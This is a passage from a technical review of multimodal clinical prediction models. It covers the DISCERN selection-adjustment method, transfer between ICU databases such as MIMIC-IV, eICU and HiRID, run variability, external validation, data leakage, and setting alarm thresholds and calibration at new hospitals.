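2. A statistical model divides patients into a few hidden disease states. Each state's frequency and average z may differ between hospitals, but the way its values vary together must be the same everywhere. This common pattern lets the method match states across hospitals without disease labels.
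3. The method finds the direction in which the states' averages move most between hospitals, after allowing for correlations. A patient's position along this direction is the selection statistic, U.
4. It subtracts the evidence that U provides from the total evidence for each state s, compared with a reference state 0.
5. A final layer combines the remaining evidence with other features of the patient to predict the recorded outcome, such as death.

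The formula for the fourth step is:

T_s = log [p(z | s) / p(z | 0)] − log [p(U | s) / p(U | 0)]

In the earlier enrolment example, U would correspond to age. The method would still assess physiology relative to a patient's age, but would no longer use old age itself as evidence of disease. All five parts train together. The method requires at least three training cohorts with different enrolment.

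Zhu and colleagues tested DISCERN on the ICU mortality task from the earlier comparison of early and late fusion. The first five methods in the table share one network design, and the last two share another. "Matched" training uses DISCERN's network and inputs but leaves out its special steps.

| Method | AUROC, eICU to MIMIC-IV | AUROC, MIMIC-IV to eICU | Log loss, eICU to MIMIC-IV | Log loss, MIMIC-IV to eICU |
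|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, early fusion | 0.808 ± 0.002 | 0.783 ± 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.373 |
| V-REx | 0.804 ± 0.009 | 0.778 ± 0.015 | 0.340 | 0.368 |
| GroupDRO | 0.810 ± 0.002 | 0.778 ± 0.015 | 0.332 | 0.378 |
| CORAL | 0.805 ± 0.003 | 0.774 ± 0.017 | 0.332 | 0.362 |
| Weight averaging | 0.820 ± 0.001 | 0.790 ± 0.013 | 0.323 | 0.349 |
| Matched ordinary training | 0.782 ± 0.017 | 0.777 ± 0.011 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
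| DISCERN | 0.818 ± 0.018 | 0.812 ± 0.016 | 0.316 | 0.328 |

DISCERN's AUROC was 0.036 and 0.035 higher than that of matched ordinary training. Most of this gain came from the fourth step. When the model used the hidden states without subtracting the evidence from U, AUROC was only 0.788 and 0.782.

The matched model was a weak baseline on MIMIC-IV, since plain early fusion did better, at 0.808. Weight averaging, which simply averages a network's weights over many points in one training run, reached 0.820 on MIMIC-IV, slightly above DISCERN. On eICU, DISCERN beat the best alternative, late fusion at 0.792, by 0.020. Each result averages only three runs.

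The theory does not fully explain the gain. In simulations with reversed enrolment, Zhu and colleagues gave the method the true underlying quantities. Subtracting the selection evidence then raised the AUROC for disease state from 0.043 to 0.883 in one setting and from 0.265 to 0.825 in another. When an encoder had to learn those quantities from the modalities, AUROC was 0.118 and 0.306, worse than guessing. The ICU model also had to learn its own representation, so its better mortality predictions do not show that it had identified real disease states.

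An earlier version of DISCERN also did worse than early fusion on the Alzheimer's data (AUROC 0.711 versus 0.738). Zhu and colleagues call the clinical results exploratory, partly because they had examined some of the target patients during development.

The choice of databases also raises doubts. MIMIC-IV covers one hospital, so any training cohorts within it must be groups of that hospital's patients. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) avoided transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* because they could not rule out that the databases share hospitals. An overlap would matter most for models trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, because their training data would include the hospital they are tested on.

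### When special methods beat pooling

None of V-REx, GroupDRO or CORAL raised AUROC by more than 0.002 over ordinary early fusion in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Londschien and colleagues cite earlier ICU research by Rockenschaub and colleagues that also found little benefit from many such methods. The benefit can also be small when data change over time. In a sepsis example from *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a method that used 1,500 unlabelled recent patients missed about as many cases as ordinary training did.

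CORAL was more useful when developers had labelled patients from the target hospital. Tranchellini and colleagues compared training methods on 216,536 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, varying the amount of target data. With fewer than about 8,000 target stays, retraining an outside model worked best, followed by pooling. Between 8,000 and 32,000, CORAL and a similar method worked best, raising AUROC by 3–8% over retraining and fine-tuning. With more than 32,000, pooling or training only on target data did at least as well as the other methods.

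The value of outside data therefore depends on how many local patients are available. The table shows AUROCs for the convolutional networks in the same study.

| Training and target data | Unchanged outside model | Local model, 5% of local training data | Local model, all local training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
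| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

Londschien and colleagues found that the outside data were worth roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients in five of their nine databases. The outside data added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, likewise found outside data useful only when local data were scarce. Simple models, such as logistic regression, transferred more reliably than complex ones.

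### How many hospitals are enough

These studies do not establish a minimum number of hospitals. DISCERN requires three, but that is a mathematical condition, and three similar hospitals would add little. Variety among hospitals probably matters more than their number. For example, Pike's observation patterns transferred from eICU's many hospitals but not from Boston alone.

Training on more hospitals does not guarantee better performance at a new one. When tested on HiRID, convolutional networks trained on eICU's many hospitals had an AUROC only 0.013 higher than those trained on MIMIC-IV's single hospital. With an LSTM, the MIMIC-IV model was slightly better (0.655 compared with 0.647). Adding patients also brings diminishing returns. Londschien and colleagues cite a finding that quadrupling the outside data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data.

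Developers can check whether their training hospitals are varied enough by adding hospitals one at a time, in several random orders, and measuring log loss at hospitals left out of training. If the loss is still falling when the last hospitals are added, another hospital is likely to help. The test hospitals should include unusual ones. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) uses a demanding test for length-of-stay prediction, training on 10 hospitals and testing on the 20 that deviate most among 206.

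Pooling the hospitals' data and training in the ordinary way is the sensible starting point, and weight averaging can be added with little extra computation. Anchor regression is worth trying when the target hospital is likely to differ greatly from the training hospitals. As with fusion designs, a more complex method should replace pooling only if its gain at hospitals left out of training is larger than the variation between runs.

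### Why equally good runs can differ elsewhere

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and chance determines which set a training run reaches. One run may produce a model that relies on the lungs in an X-ray, while another produces one that relies partly on a marker from the portable machine. Because of this problem, called underspecification, both models could have an AUROC of 0.85 at the development hospital but perform differently at a hospital where the marker has a different relationship to the outcome.

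Developers need to score every training run at both the development hospital and a hospital left out of training. Testing more patients at the development hospital will not reveal that a model relies on a hospital-specific marker if the marker works for those patients too. If the runs agree at the development hospital but disagree at the other, the training data have not determined which patterns the model uses.

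Three runs, a common number in these studies, give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the estimate. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, early fusion varied less between runs than late fusion in one direction of transfer but more in the other, so three runs cannot show which design is more stable.

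### When a ranking of fusion designs means nothing

Yin and colleagues' CareBench results show how much repeated runs can differ. For predicting death, the fusion method MMTM had an AUPRC of 0.357 ± 0.054 over three runs, while InfoReg had 0.480 ± 0.002. A developer who trained MMTM only once could easily have got 0.30 or 0.41.

To judge a difference between two methods, developers can calculate its standard error from the standard deviations of their runs:

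standard error = √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 3)

The 3 in the formula is the number of runs per method. The table applies the formula to CareBench's results for patients with both records and X-rays.

| Comparison | Difference in AUPRC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Death: DrFuse over InfoReg | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Death: records-only LSTM over concatenation | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Death: InfoReg over concatenation | 0.047 | 0.010 |
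| Death: InfoReg over MMTM | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Conditions: InfoReg over records-only Transformer | 0.023 | 0.002 |

When two methods have three runs each, the difference between them should be at least 2.8 standard errors to count as clear, or about 4.3 if one method varies much more than the other. DrFuse's first place for predicting death is therefore not a clear lead, because the top five methods, with AUPRCs from 0.470 to 0.481, are effectively tied. The apparent harm from concatenating X-rays with records could also be chance.

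InfoReg's lead over concatenation is just large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs. Its lead over MMTM is more than twice as large but falls slightly short of that standard, because MMTM's runs vary so much. The result for identifying conditions is much clearer, probably because averaging over 25 conditions reduces the variation. None of these standard errors includes the uncertainty from having a limited number of test patients, so the real uncertainty is larger.

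### How much one patient's risk can change

Two runs can have the same AUROC and calibration but give the same patient very different risks, because errors in opposite directions cancel out across patients. The statisticians Riley and Collins proposed a way to measure this instability with bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by drawing patients at random with replacement:

1. Build the model on all the development patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
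2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size and repeat the entire process of building the model, including choosing variables and settings.
3. Use the new model to predict the risks of the original patients.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, ideally at least 200, and plot each patient's new risks against the original one.

A narrow band on the plot means the predictions are stable. The average absolute difference between the new and original predicted risks summarises the result for each patient, as does the share of new models that would change the decision to raise an alarm.

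Suppose a model predicts a 22% risk for a patient, and the alarm threshold is 25%. Five new models, each trained on a different sample of patients, predict 12%, 18%, 25%, 31% and 40%. Their average absolute difference from the original prediction is 8.8 percentage points, and three of the five would raise an alarm although the original did not. Whether staff receive an alert about this patient therefore depends largely on which patients were in the training data.

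Retraining a large multimodal network 200 times may take too much computation. Developers can use fewer repeats (Pike used 30), or they can freeze the encoders and retrain only the fusion layers, although freezing will miss any instability in the encoders. They can separate the causes of instability by first keeping the patients fixed and changing only the random seed, the number that controls the starting weights and patient order. If they have data from many hospitals, they can also resample whole hospitals to see how much the predictions depend on which hospitals took part.

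Averaging the predictions of several runs reduces the variation. If the runs' errors are independent, the average of five runs varies 1/√5, or about 45%, as much as a single run. A patient's predicted risk that typically varies by 6 percentage points between single runs would vary by about 2.7 points between such averages. Averaging cannot correct a shortcut that every run has learned. It can also make the predicted risks less extreme, so developers should check the calibration of the averaged model. They should decide on the number of runs in advance and use the average at the target hospital, because the run that scores best at the development hospital may not be the best elsewhere.

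## Testing the model at hospitals that took no part in building it

External validation of a multimodal model should measure how well the whole model performs at a new hospital and whether it still outperforms a model that uses only health records. The model's performance and its advantage over the records-only model can change in different directions, as the invented AUROCs below illustrate.

| Hospital | Records only | Records and X-ray | Gain from the X-ray |
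|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 0.85 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| Target hospital A | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Target hospital B | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |

At hospital A, predictions would be slightly better without the X-ray, although the combined model still ranks patients fairly well. The combined model loses more accuracy at hospital B than at hospital A, but adding the X-ray improves predictions more at hospital B than it did at the development hospital.

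### How to run the test

1. Set whole hospitals aside before development begins. Their patients should play no part in choosing variables, settings or the point at which training stops. Developers with only a few hospitals can use internal-external validation, but they must repeat every development step each time they leave a hospital out.
2. Keep each patient on one side of the split. All of a patient's admissions, ECGs and X-rays belong either to training or to testing, even if the patient moved between hospitals.
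3. Freeze the model. This covers the weights, the scaling, the values that fill gaps, the rules for absent data types and the alarm threshold. If developers later adjust any of these to the new hospital, they have a different model and need further patients to test it.
4. Run a records-only model on the same patients. It should have had the same tuning effort as the multimodal one. An unusually easy or difficult group of patients then affects both models.
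5. Calculate the results within each hospital, and report them all alongside the average. Pooling the patients first can reward a model for recognising which hospital a patient came from, as it did with the pneumonia X-rays.
6. Calculate intervals by resampling hospitals as well as patients.

### From eight hospitals to the next one

Suppose a developer tests a model at eight hospitals, each with 5,000 patients and 250 deaths. The mean AUROC is 0.88, the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.03, and the standard error of the mean is about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is then 0.86 to 0.90. That interval describes the average hospital. A hospital considering the model needs a prediction interval, the range in which the AUROC at one new hospital is likely to fall:

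mean ± t × √(between-hospital SD² + standard error²)

With eight hospitals, *t* is 2.45, so the interval is 0.88 ± 2.45 × √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.80 to 0.96. Testing at 80 hospitals would narrow it only to about 0.82 to 0.94, because the differences between hospitals would remain. The formula assumes that AUROCs follow a roughly normal distribution and that the new hospital resembles those in the test. The second assumption would fail for a children's hospital if the eight tested were general hospitals.

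Resampling only patients misses most of this variation. If the developer pooled all 40,000 patients and resampled them, the standard error would be about 0.005, half what it should be, because every resample would contain the same eight hospitals. The better method is to draw eight hospitals at random with replacement, then draw patients within each, and repeat this many times.

Small hospitals create the opposite problem. With 50 deaths among 1,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.03. Eight hospitals of that size would appear to differ by chance even if the model worked equally well at all of them. Analysts therefore subtract the variance due to chance from the observed variance to get the between-hospital standard deviation in the formula.

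The same calculation applies to the gain from an added data type. If adding the X-ray raises AUROC by 0.02 on average, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.015 and a standard error of 0.005, the average gain is clearly positive. But the prediction interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, and the model would perform better without the X-ray at about one new hospital in eight.

### Leakage between training and test data

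Leakage occurs when a model has information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. A common form is having the same patients in the training and test data. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this overlap using 29,083 Boston X-rays from 10,479 patients. They trained models to predict eight diagnoses from 11 record variables, such as age and heart rate, and from an existing X-ray network's scores for 11 findings. The table shows the average AUROC when they assigned X-rays to the training and test sets at random, and when they kept all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

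| Inputs | X-rays split at random | Patients kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.960 | 0.592 |
| X-ray scores only | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| Both | 0.834 | 0.594 |

In this dataset, all of a patient's X-rays carried the same record values and the same diagnoses, even when they were taken years apart. The record values could therefore identify the patient. For 78% of the test X-rays, the training data contained an X-ray with identical record values. A lookup table that copied the diagnoses from that X-ray did almost as well as the best records-only models.

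Leakage also distorted the comparison between data types. With the random split, adding the X-ray seemed to lower AUROC by 0.126, probably because it diluted the information that identified each patient. When all of a patient's records were kept on the same side of the split, adding the X-ray scores made almost no difference. The random split inflated results much less when Bui and colleagues took the diagnoses from each X-ray's own report, so that they could differ between a patient's images. Patient overlap is therefore most harmful when the same outcome repeats across a patient's records, as with many chronic diseases.

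A pre-trained encoder's training data can include images from the test patients. In one experiment, RAD-DINO, a public X-ray encoder, had been trained on 96.6% of the images, although without diagnoses. Adding it to a model based on age and earlier diagnoses raised AUROC from 0.741 to 0.766. An encoder that had not been trained on any of the images raised it only to 0.750, a gain that could be due to chance. The two encoders also differ in design, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the earlier exposure helped.

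The choice of record variables had a larger effect on how useful the X-ray appeared. For the same diagnoses, adding RAD-DINO to the 11 original record variables raised AUROC by 0.071, nearly three times the gain from adding it to age and earlier diagnoses. Almost any added data type can look useful when the records-only model lacks easily available information.

Testing a model at another hospital usually avoids overlap between training and test patients. However, it cannot reveal inputs that would not yet be available when the prediction is made, such as length of stay, because they inflate accuracy at every hospital. Clinical notes pose a similar risk because they may record a decision to stop treatment before the patient dies. Mamandipoor and colleagues searched notes from the first 24 hours for phrases such as "comfort measures only" and found them for 1.5% of patients. Excluding those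 patients from the test did not change the results.

Separate databases can also overlap. A model trained on MIMIC-III, for example, may meet some of the same patients in MIMIC-IV.

Developers can check for patient overlap by using a lookup table like the one above and comparing results for patients who do and do not appear in the training data. They should count patients as well as images. The Boston dataset had 150 X-rays labelled with scoliosis, but they came from only 45 people.

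### How little external evidence there is

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, reviewed 86 studies published between 2010 and April 2025. Only eight included external validation. Fifty-eight relied on a random split of their data, and two split it by time. The most common combination was structured records with text, used in 46 studies. Sixteen studies combined only structured records and images, and ten combined only structured records and waveforms. At most eight of these 26 studies can have included external validation.

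In the same review, multimodal models performed better than single-modality models in 69 of 73 studies that compared them. Three studies had mixed results and one found the multimodal model worse. Among the 61 studies that reported AUROC, the average relative improvement was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 5.7%), which would raise an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.89.

Publication bias would produce one-sided results like these. Suppose many teams add a data type that has no effect, and each measures the gain with a standard error of 0.02. Half of them will find a gain by chance, averaging 0.016. If only those teams publish, every published comparison will favour the multimodal model. The false gain in this example is less than half the average improvement in the review, so some of the benefit is probably real.

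Other choices also favor good results. When a study tried several fusion methods, the reviewers used the best result, which is probably partly luck. They also excluded preprints, where disappointing results might appear, as Schouten and colleagues did in their broader review. Researchers said they followed TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, in only two of the 86 studies, and they followed its AI version in one. Developers can reduce this bias by publishing their test plan in advance and reporting every model they run at the outside hospitals.

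External tests are also subject to publication bias, since a team whose model fails at other hospitals has less reason to publish. The few published tests may therefore overstate how well models work at new hospitals.

### Tests that left the added data behind

Mamandipoor and colleagues ran one of the largest external tests of a model designed to be multimodal. Their abstract reports 203,434 ICU admissions in total, although the four groups they describe add up to about 256,500. The version with structured data, trained in Boston, had an AUROC of 0.92 there, 0.89 in the Swiss HiRID database and 0.87 across eICU. They also tested it at eight individual eICU hospitals, where its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Eight results with that range typically have a standard deviation of about 0.03, as in the worked example, though some of the spread will be due to chance.

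AUPRC fell further, from about 0.52 in Boston to 0.34 in eICU, partly because eICU had a lower death rate. The timing of deaths can also affect AUROC. In Boston, the model had an AUROC of 0.96 for deaths in the first day after the prediction, 0.91 for deaths later in the first week and 0.88 for deaths after that. A hospital where patients tend to die sooner could therefore give a higher AUROC without the model being any better.

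The team could test the notes and X-rays only in Boston, and their benefit is uncertain even there. In MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, adding demographics and existing diseases to the time-varying records raised AUROC from 0.912 to 0.921. Among the patients who had notes, adding the notes along with those variables raised it from 0.905 to 0.913. The notes therefore seem to have done little or nothing to improve how the model ranked patients by risk, although the two groups of patients differ slightly.

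Among patients who also had X-rays, AUROC rose by 0.017 when the team added all the other data at once. If demographics and existing diseases contributed about 0.009 of this, as they did among all MIMIC-IV patients, notes and X-rays together contributed about 0.008. Measuring their contribution directly would require testing a model with all the structured data but no notes or X-rays on the same 9,881 patients.

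*Multimodal artificial intelligence for cross-population prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events* (2026) combines heart ultrasound, ECGs and blood markers from 12,845 people in five groups. Its model had external AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.92, higher than those of established risk scores and other types of model. The models compared differ in method as well as inputs, so this study also does not isolate the benefit of any one data type. Two of the five groups lacked some of the data types.

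Pike's cross-database tests and those in the DISCERN study, described earlier, used only structured records. In the two-hospital study of kidney injury, adding text to laboratory values helped only slightly at the outside hospital.

### Tests that measured the gain at a new hospital

The clearest test of models that combine patient records with X-rays dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Developing and validating multi-modal models for mortality prediction in COVID-19 patients* (2021), Wu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues trained models to predict death within 30 days, using data from 1,628 patients in a network of Madrid hospitals. One model used records of existing diseases and laboratory values, another used the first chest X-ray, and a third used the records plus the X-ray model's prediction. They then tested all three at a community hospital in Hoboken, New Jersey,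 and a university hospital in Seoul.

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | AUROC, records | AUROC, X-ray | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid (internal test) | 1,628 | 189 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hoboken | 201 | 87 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Seoul | 315 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The total score changed greatly between hospitals, but the gain from the X-ray stayed between 0.02 and 0.03. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the X-ray also helps at new hospitals. A gain of 0.02 with 87 deaths could easily be chance, and the five deaths in Seoul are too few for a firm conclusion. Survivors in Seoul had an average age of 46, compared with 66 in Madrid, so they were probably easier to distinguish from the older patients who died, and the high AUROC there does not mean that the model improved.

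The gain also applies only to patients who had an X-ray on admission. The researchers excluded those without one, who made up 32% of the original group in Madrid, 17% in Hoboken and 1% in Seoul.

Their method of testing is still useful because it lets an outside hospital validate a model without releasing its records. Two doctors at the Hoboken hospital, who had not helped tune the models, ran the developers' code on their own patients' data.

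Shibata, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *CardioCLIP*, using ECGs and X-rays but no health records. CardioCLIP first learns to match ECGs and X-rays from the same patient on the same day. A second network then takes an ECG, an X-ray or both, in either order, and predicts heart abnormalities. The team trained it on patients from a hospital in Kobe, Japan, and tested it on 40,285 patients in MIMIC-IV. Because MIMIC-IV lacked consistent data on the original outcomes, they replaced high BNP, the heart failure marker, with high NT-proBNP, a related marker.

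| Hospital and outcome | AUROC, ECG | AUROC, X-ray | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe, high BNP | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Boston, high NT-proBNP | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The combined model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in Boston, and its lead over the better single test grew from 0.01 to 0.04. With so many patients, a gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The X-ray may have compensated for a weaker ECG signal there, which would be a real advantage of having two data types. The change of outcome and the different mix of patients could also explain the larger lead.

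This result does not show that either the ECG or the X-ray adds predictive information beyond a patient's health record. Age and kidney function both affect NT-proBNP, so a records-only model using them might do well. The external test also left out weakly pumping hearts, the outcome for which combining the ECG and X-ray had helped most in Kobe. There, each scored 0.82 alone, and the two together scored up to 0.87.

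Another design uses the extra data type only during training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARDIAC-FM*, trained an encoder on 57,609 pairs of ECGs and heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large research study. The model needs only the ECG once trained, so hospitals without MRI can use it. It outperformed single-modality models in two outside groups of research volunteers, and adding established clinical risk scores further improved its ranking of patients by risk. The benefit of training with MRI therefore held in other groups, though hospital patients are usually sicker than volunteers and their ECGs may be noisier.

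### A fall on later patients that may reflect leakage

A model's accuracy may fall on new data because the original figure was too high, rather than because the model transfers badly. *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, describes a possible example, CaMPNet, which was developed on 384,877 Boston ECGs. The model combines the ECG waveform with nine measurements calculated by the ECG machine and the patient's age and sex, so it uses very little of the health record. It predicts 12 heart conditions and whether the ECG is normal. Its average AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.715 on the latest 10% of ECGs, which the developers had kept for a final test.

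| Category | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, later ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.907 | 0.862 |
| Heart failure | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.797 | 0.569 |
| Mitral valve disease | 0.771 | 0.578 |

The developers attribute the fall to changes over time in equipment, patients and labelling. But Bui and colleagues point out that sorting MIMIC-IV patients by recorded date puts them in nearly random order, because the dataset's dates are randomly shifted. If the CaMPNet team sorted by those dates, the ECGs they treated as later did not come from a later period.

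Patient overlap could explain the fall instead, although real changes over time remain possible. The team split the other 90% of ECGs at random and does not mention keeping each patient's ECGs together. The database has about five ECGs per patient, so without that step many patients in the internal test would also have been in the training data. The final 10% would contain mostly new patients, because the random shift moves all of a patient's dates by the same amount. In that case, 0.715 would be the better estimate of the model's accuracy for new patients, even at the same hospital. The largest falls in the table fit this explanation, because they are in conditions that are hard to see on an ECG and that a model might predict by recognising the patient.

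The team ran only the full model on the later ECGs, so the test also doesn't show whether the added inputs helped. In the internal test, CaMPNet's AUROC was 0.051 higher than that of the team's own waveform-only model, but 0.003 lower than that of a waveform-only network from earlier research.

### How many patients a useful test needs

A hospital can test whether an added data type helps its own patients by running the multimodal and records-only models on past cases. Detecting a small gain requires many patients. Suppose the records-only model has an AUROC of about 0.88, 10% of patients die, and the two models' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8 across repeated samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 in AUROC, the hospital would need data on about 400 deaths, and so about 4,000 patients who have the added data type.

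Few hospitals can collect that many quickly on their own. Several hospitals can run the same frozen models and share only their results, as the Hoboken doctors did. This would also show how much the gain varies between hospitals.

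## Setting alarm thresholds and checking predicted risks at the target hospital

A model that ranks patients well at the target hospital can still produce alarms that staff learn to ignore. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which usually corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. The table shows its alarms among 1,000 patients at two hospitals that differ only in how common the outcome is.

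| | Outcome in 10% | Outcome in 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 30 |
| True alarms | 80 | 24 |
| False alarms | 180 | 194 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 31% | 11% |

AUROC is the same at both hospitals, but staff at the second get eight false alarms for each true one, compared with about two at the first. The second hospital could raise the threshold until 31% of its alarms were correct, as at the first. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the outcome, this would lower sensitivity from 80% to about 41%.

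### A prospective test at two San Diego hospitals

In *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) tested fixed alarm thresholds on new patients in two medical ICUs at two University of California San Diego hospitals from October 2024 to May 2025. Their models predict whether a patient will need invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. They developed the multimodal models on 17,167 encounters from the same health system between 2016 and 2023, all with a chest X-ray close enough in time to the prediction.

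The records-only model, Vent.io, uses vital signs, laboratory values, medicines, existing diseases and the time since each measurement. The multimodal models start from Vent.io's weights and add the latest X-ray through a gate, which sets how much the image counts for each patient. For patients without an X-ray from the ICU, the researchers accepted one taken elsewhere in the hospital during the previous 72 hours. They tried two pre-trained X-ray encoders, REMEDIS and MedInsight. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of about 60% on validation data and kept it fixed. They also asked physicians to make predictions.

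| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent.io (records only) | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.368 | 0.139 |
| Gated model, REMEDIS | 0.860 | 0.391 | 0.831 | 0.243 |
| Gated model, MedInsight | 0.858 | 0.304 | 0.910 | 0.318 |
| Physicians | – | 0.214 | 0.961 | 0.250 |

Both gated models ranked patients much better than Vent.io but missed most of those who needed ventilation. None of the three thresholds gave the intended sensitivity, because Vent.io's threshold was too low and the gated models' thresholds were too high.

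These percentages are based on small and partly unclear counts. The study describes 247 encounters with a physician's prediction, 14 of which led to ventilation. Physicians foresaw 3 of the 14, although their median confidence was 8 out of 10. The models' sensitivities do not match whole counts out of 14, but they do match 17, 9 and 7 out of 23, and the other figures fit about 166 patients who did not need ventilation. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are roughly 54% to 87% for Vent.io, 22% to 59% with REMEDIS and 16% to 51% with MedInsight. Chance could easily explain why Vent.io's sensitivity differed from 60%, but it is less likely to explain the other two differences.

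These counts would also make the comparison with physicians unfair, because about 12% of the models' patients would have needed ventilation, compared with 6% of the physicians' patients. At a 6% rate, the REMEDIS model's PPV would be about 12% instead of 24%, well below the physicians' 25%.

On the same reconstructed counts, Vent.io gave 8 more true alarms and 77 more false alarms than the REMEDIS model. A unit willing to accept ten false alarms to find one more patient would do slightly better with Vent.io at these thresholds, despite its lower AUROC. The REMEDIS model ranks patients better, so lowering its threshold might be better still, but Lu and Nemati report only one threshold per model.

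The gain in AUROC also depends on the fusion method, which mattered at least as much as the X-ray itself in a separate test on internal data. A records-only model trained on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.757. Adding X-rays through attention raised it to 0.776, and adding them through the gate raised it to 0.833. Both hospitals belong to the system that developed the model, which makes this a temporal validation. A threshold chosen in the same way could miss its target by more at an unrelated hospital.

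### Choosing the threshold

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to ask clinicians how many false alarms they would accept to find one patient who will have the outcome. If they would accept nine, they should act at a predicted risk of 10%. The same threshold suits hospitals with different outcome rates, but only if about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome at each hospital.

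A hospital can choose a threshold to reach a certain sensitivity even if the predicted risks are inaccurate, but it needs data from local patients who had the outcome. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 such patients, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 370. A hospital with fewer can still run the model without showing its predictions and count how many alarms each threshold would produce per day. Staff can use the count to judge whether the workload is acceptable, but not whether the alarms are correct. Counting alarms is especially important for a model like Vent.io, which makes a new prediction every hour and so could raise an alarm up to 24 times a day for each patient.

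Thresholds tuned at the development hospital are a poor substitute for these local checks. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tuned thresholds for 24 two-class medical imaging tasks on test sets with equal numbers of each class. The thresholds were no longer optimal when the researchers made one class up to ten times as common as the other.

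### How class weighting distorts risks

Predicted risks can be wrong even at the hospital where a model was developed. Mamandipoor and colleagues' model overestimated risk, probably because the team oversampled patients who died and gave extra weight to errors on them. Both steps train a model as if deaths were more common than they are.

The size of the distortion follows from the log loss. Suppose a group of similar patients has a true risk *p*, and errors on deaths count *w* times as much as errors on survivors. The predicted risk *q* that minimises the weighted loss satisfies:

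q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The weighting therefore multiplies the predicted odds of death by *w*. If 4.6% of patients die, making deaths and survivors count equally requires a weight of about 21. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a predicted risk of 52%.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested three ways of balancing training data on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients: duplicating patients with the rarer outcome, removing patients with the more common one, and creating artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. None improved AUROC overall, and all raised the Brier score, by 0.029 to 0.080. The table shows results for two of the methods in a model that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care, where 4.6% of patient-days had the outcome.

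| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.034 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Deaths duplicated | 0.88 | 0.037 | −0.91 | 0.66 |
| Survivors removed | 0.88 | 0.155 | −3.16 | 0.91 |

The formula gives an intercept of −ln(21), about −3.0, which is close to the result when the researchers removed survivors. Subtracting ln(*w*) from every log-odds would correct most of that error, but it would not fix the model trained on duplicated deaths. That model's slope also fell, perhaps because its decision trees overfitted the repeated patients.

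One model did rank patients better after balancing. For low blood sugar in eICU, removing patients without the outcome raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The version trained on the original, unbalanced data was also poorly calibrated, with a calibration slope of only 0.11. Andersen and colleagues advise developers to train on the original data and, if they want higher sensitivity, lower the alarm threshold.

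### Correcting for a different outcome frequency

A similar formula can adapt a model to a hospital where the outcome is rarer or more common:

new odds = old odds × (target's outcome odds / development hospital's outcome odds)

If 10% of patients have the outcome at the development hospital and 3% at the target, the ratio of the target odds to the development odds is (0.03/0.97) / (0.10/0.90), or 0.278. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying these by the ratio gives 0.12, so the corrected risk is about 11%. Without the correction, an alarm set at 25% would go off for patients whose actual risk is as low as 8.5%.

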